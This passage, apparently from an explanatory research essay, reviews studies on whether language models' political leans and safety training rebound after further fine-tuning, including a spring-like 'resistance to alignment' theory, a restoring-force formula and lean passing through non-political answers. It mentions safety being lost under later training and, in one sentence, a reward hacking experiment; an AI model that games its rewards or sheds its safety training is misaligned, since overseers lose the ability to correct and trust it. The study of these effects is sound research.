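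The same political lean can therefore look easy or hard to remove depending on the training method. If a developer reports that balanced training failed to shift its model, the lean may be firmly established, or the developer may have used a method that preserves existing leans.

### Whether an old stance comes back

Liu and colleagues also tested how stable a model's new lean is. They compared copies that had kept one lean throughout post-training with copies that had started on one side and ended on the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on answers from the party opposed to its current lean. The table shows how many of the answers that had matched each copy's lean before this fine-tuning switched to the other party's.

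| First lean | Lean before the test | Switched, after one later training stage | Switched, after two later training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 26% | 28% |
| Republican | Democratic | 37% | 83% |
| Republican | Republican | 20% | 25% |
| Democratic | Republican | 35% | 62% |

A copy that had switched from Republican to Democratic was much easier to move to Republican answers than one that had always leaned Democratic, even when the two had the same final lean. The same was true in the other direction. Liu and colleagues had chosen the first lean, so there is no reason to think it was truer or more natural than the second.

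Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, had earlier proposed a theory of why models return to previous behaviour. They treat a model as a way of compressing all its training data and compare each dataset to a spring, with larger datasets acting as stiffer springs. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the data used to teach neutrality, the disturbance would damage the model's fit to the neutrality data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

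Their experiments were about film reviews and safety, not politics. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples got worse faster at first, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round of training pushed the models in the opposite direction from the first, so they did not return to their pretrained behaviour on their own.

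Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that this rebound also works in reverse. Models that they had trained to misbehave quickly improved when retrained on harmless data. Their theory describes a force that resists change in either direction. Let p be the probability that a model shows the trained behaviour. In the simplest case, the force is

F = −p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂,

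where c₁ measures how narrow the model's range of answers is when it shows the behaviour, and c₂ measures the same when it does not. If both equal c, this becomes F = c(1 − 2p). A model that shows the behaviour 90 per cent of the time feels a pull of 0.8c away from it, and a model that shows it 10 per cent of the time feels an equal pull towards it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the behaviour is true, good or likely to emerge in other models.

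The formula also predicts that narrow training data will produce a stronger rebound. Huang and colleagues tested this by teaching models safety with four datasets, which ranged from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. The models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster. If the same applies to politics, a model that has learned neutrality from a few stock phrases about complex issues should lose it more easily than one trained on varied examples.

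Safety also declined when the later training used ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety. This is the closest of these results to a spontaneous return to earlier behavior. However, all the models had already trained on that instruction dataset before they learned safety, so the decline may have come from repeating that earlier training.

A model can return to its earlier behaviour and still be changed by the training in between. Huang and colleagues reversed a trained behaviour until the models scored about the same as before they had learned it, then taught it again. The longer the models had trained on it the first time, the faster they relearned it. As in Jose and Stastny's reward hacking experiment, earlier training affected how the models learned later without showing in their answers before the new training.

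### Why a return would not show convergence

Suppose several companies train their models to be neutral, and further training on ordinary text then makes all of them lean left again. That would be good evidence that the lean came from something earlier than the neutrality training, probably pretraining. It would not show that capable models tend to reach left-leaning stances regardless of their training data.

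Ceron and colleagues found that even separate training collections can lean the same way. If each model returned to the stances in its own pretraining data, all of them would return to the left. Such a return is therefore equally consistent with a shared default and with a convergent value.

Liu and colleagues showed that a default can come back this way. Copies that began with a Republican lean readily returned to it, even though the lean came from a mixture of answers the researchers had picked.

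A political lean can also pass from one model to another through training data that isn't about politics. Liu and colleagues had their politically trained models answer mathematics, general-knowledge and common-sense questions, none of which called for an opinion, then trained smaller models from three families on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' party lean. A model pretrained on unusual text could therefore still acquire the common lean if its developer trained it on answers from a rival's model.

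A more informative experiment would start with base models pretrained on right-leaning text and keep other models' outputs out of their training. Researchers would train these models to be neutral, continue training them without political content, and see which way they moved. If they moved back to the right, the most likely explanation would be that models return to the slant of their pretraining data. If they moved left, and more capable models moved further, that would be evidence of a convergent value.

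### What thin neutrality says about the stance beneath it

Models learn to write neutrally with little training. If that training mainly teaches them a neutrality norm, the result shows that the norm is easy to learn but is weak evidence of how hard it is to change what they choose when the norm doesn't apply.

Thin neutrality doesn't show that the underlying stance is deep either. A model might keep a stance after neutrality training because it holds that stance firmly, or because the training put no pressure on it. Training can change more than a model's phrasing. Phan and colleagues' consistency training, for example, moved Qwen's forced choices partway to the centre. Results like this help show whether stances shift easily, which a more balanced essay about abortion doesn't do.

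Post-training may make a model's open answers more neutral while moving its forced choices to the left. Tam found that the assistant wrote more neutrally than the base model. Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than base models on survey statements. The two studies used different tests, so they don't establish that both changes happened in the same model. If both did, the assistant's neutral writing would hide a stance that post-training had strengthened.
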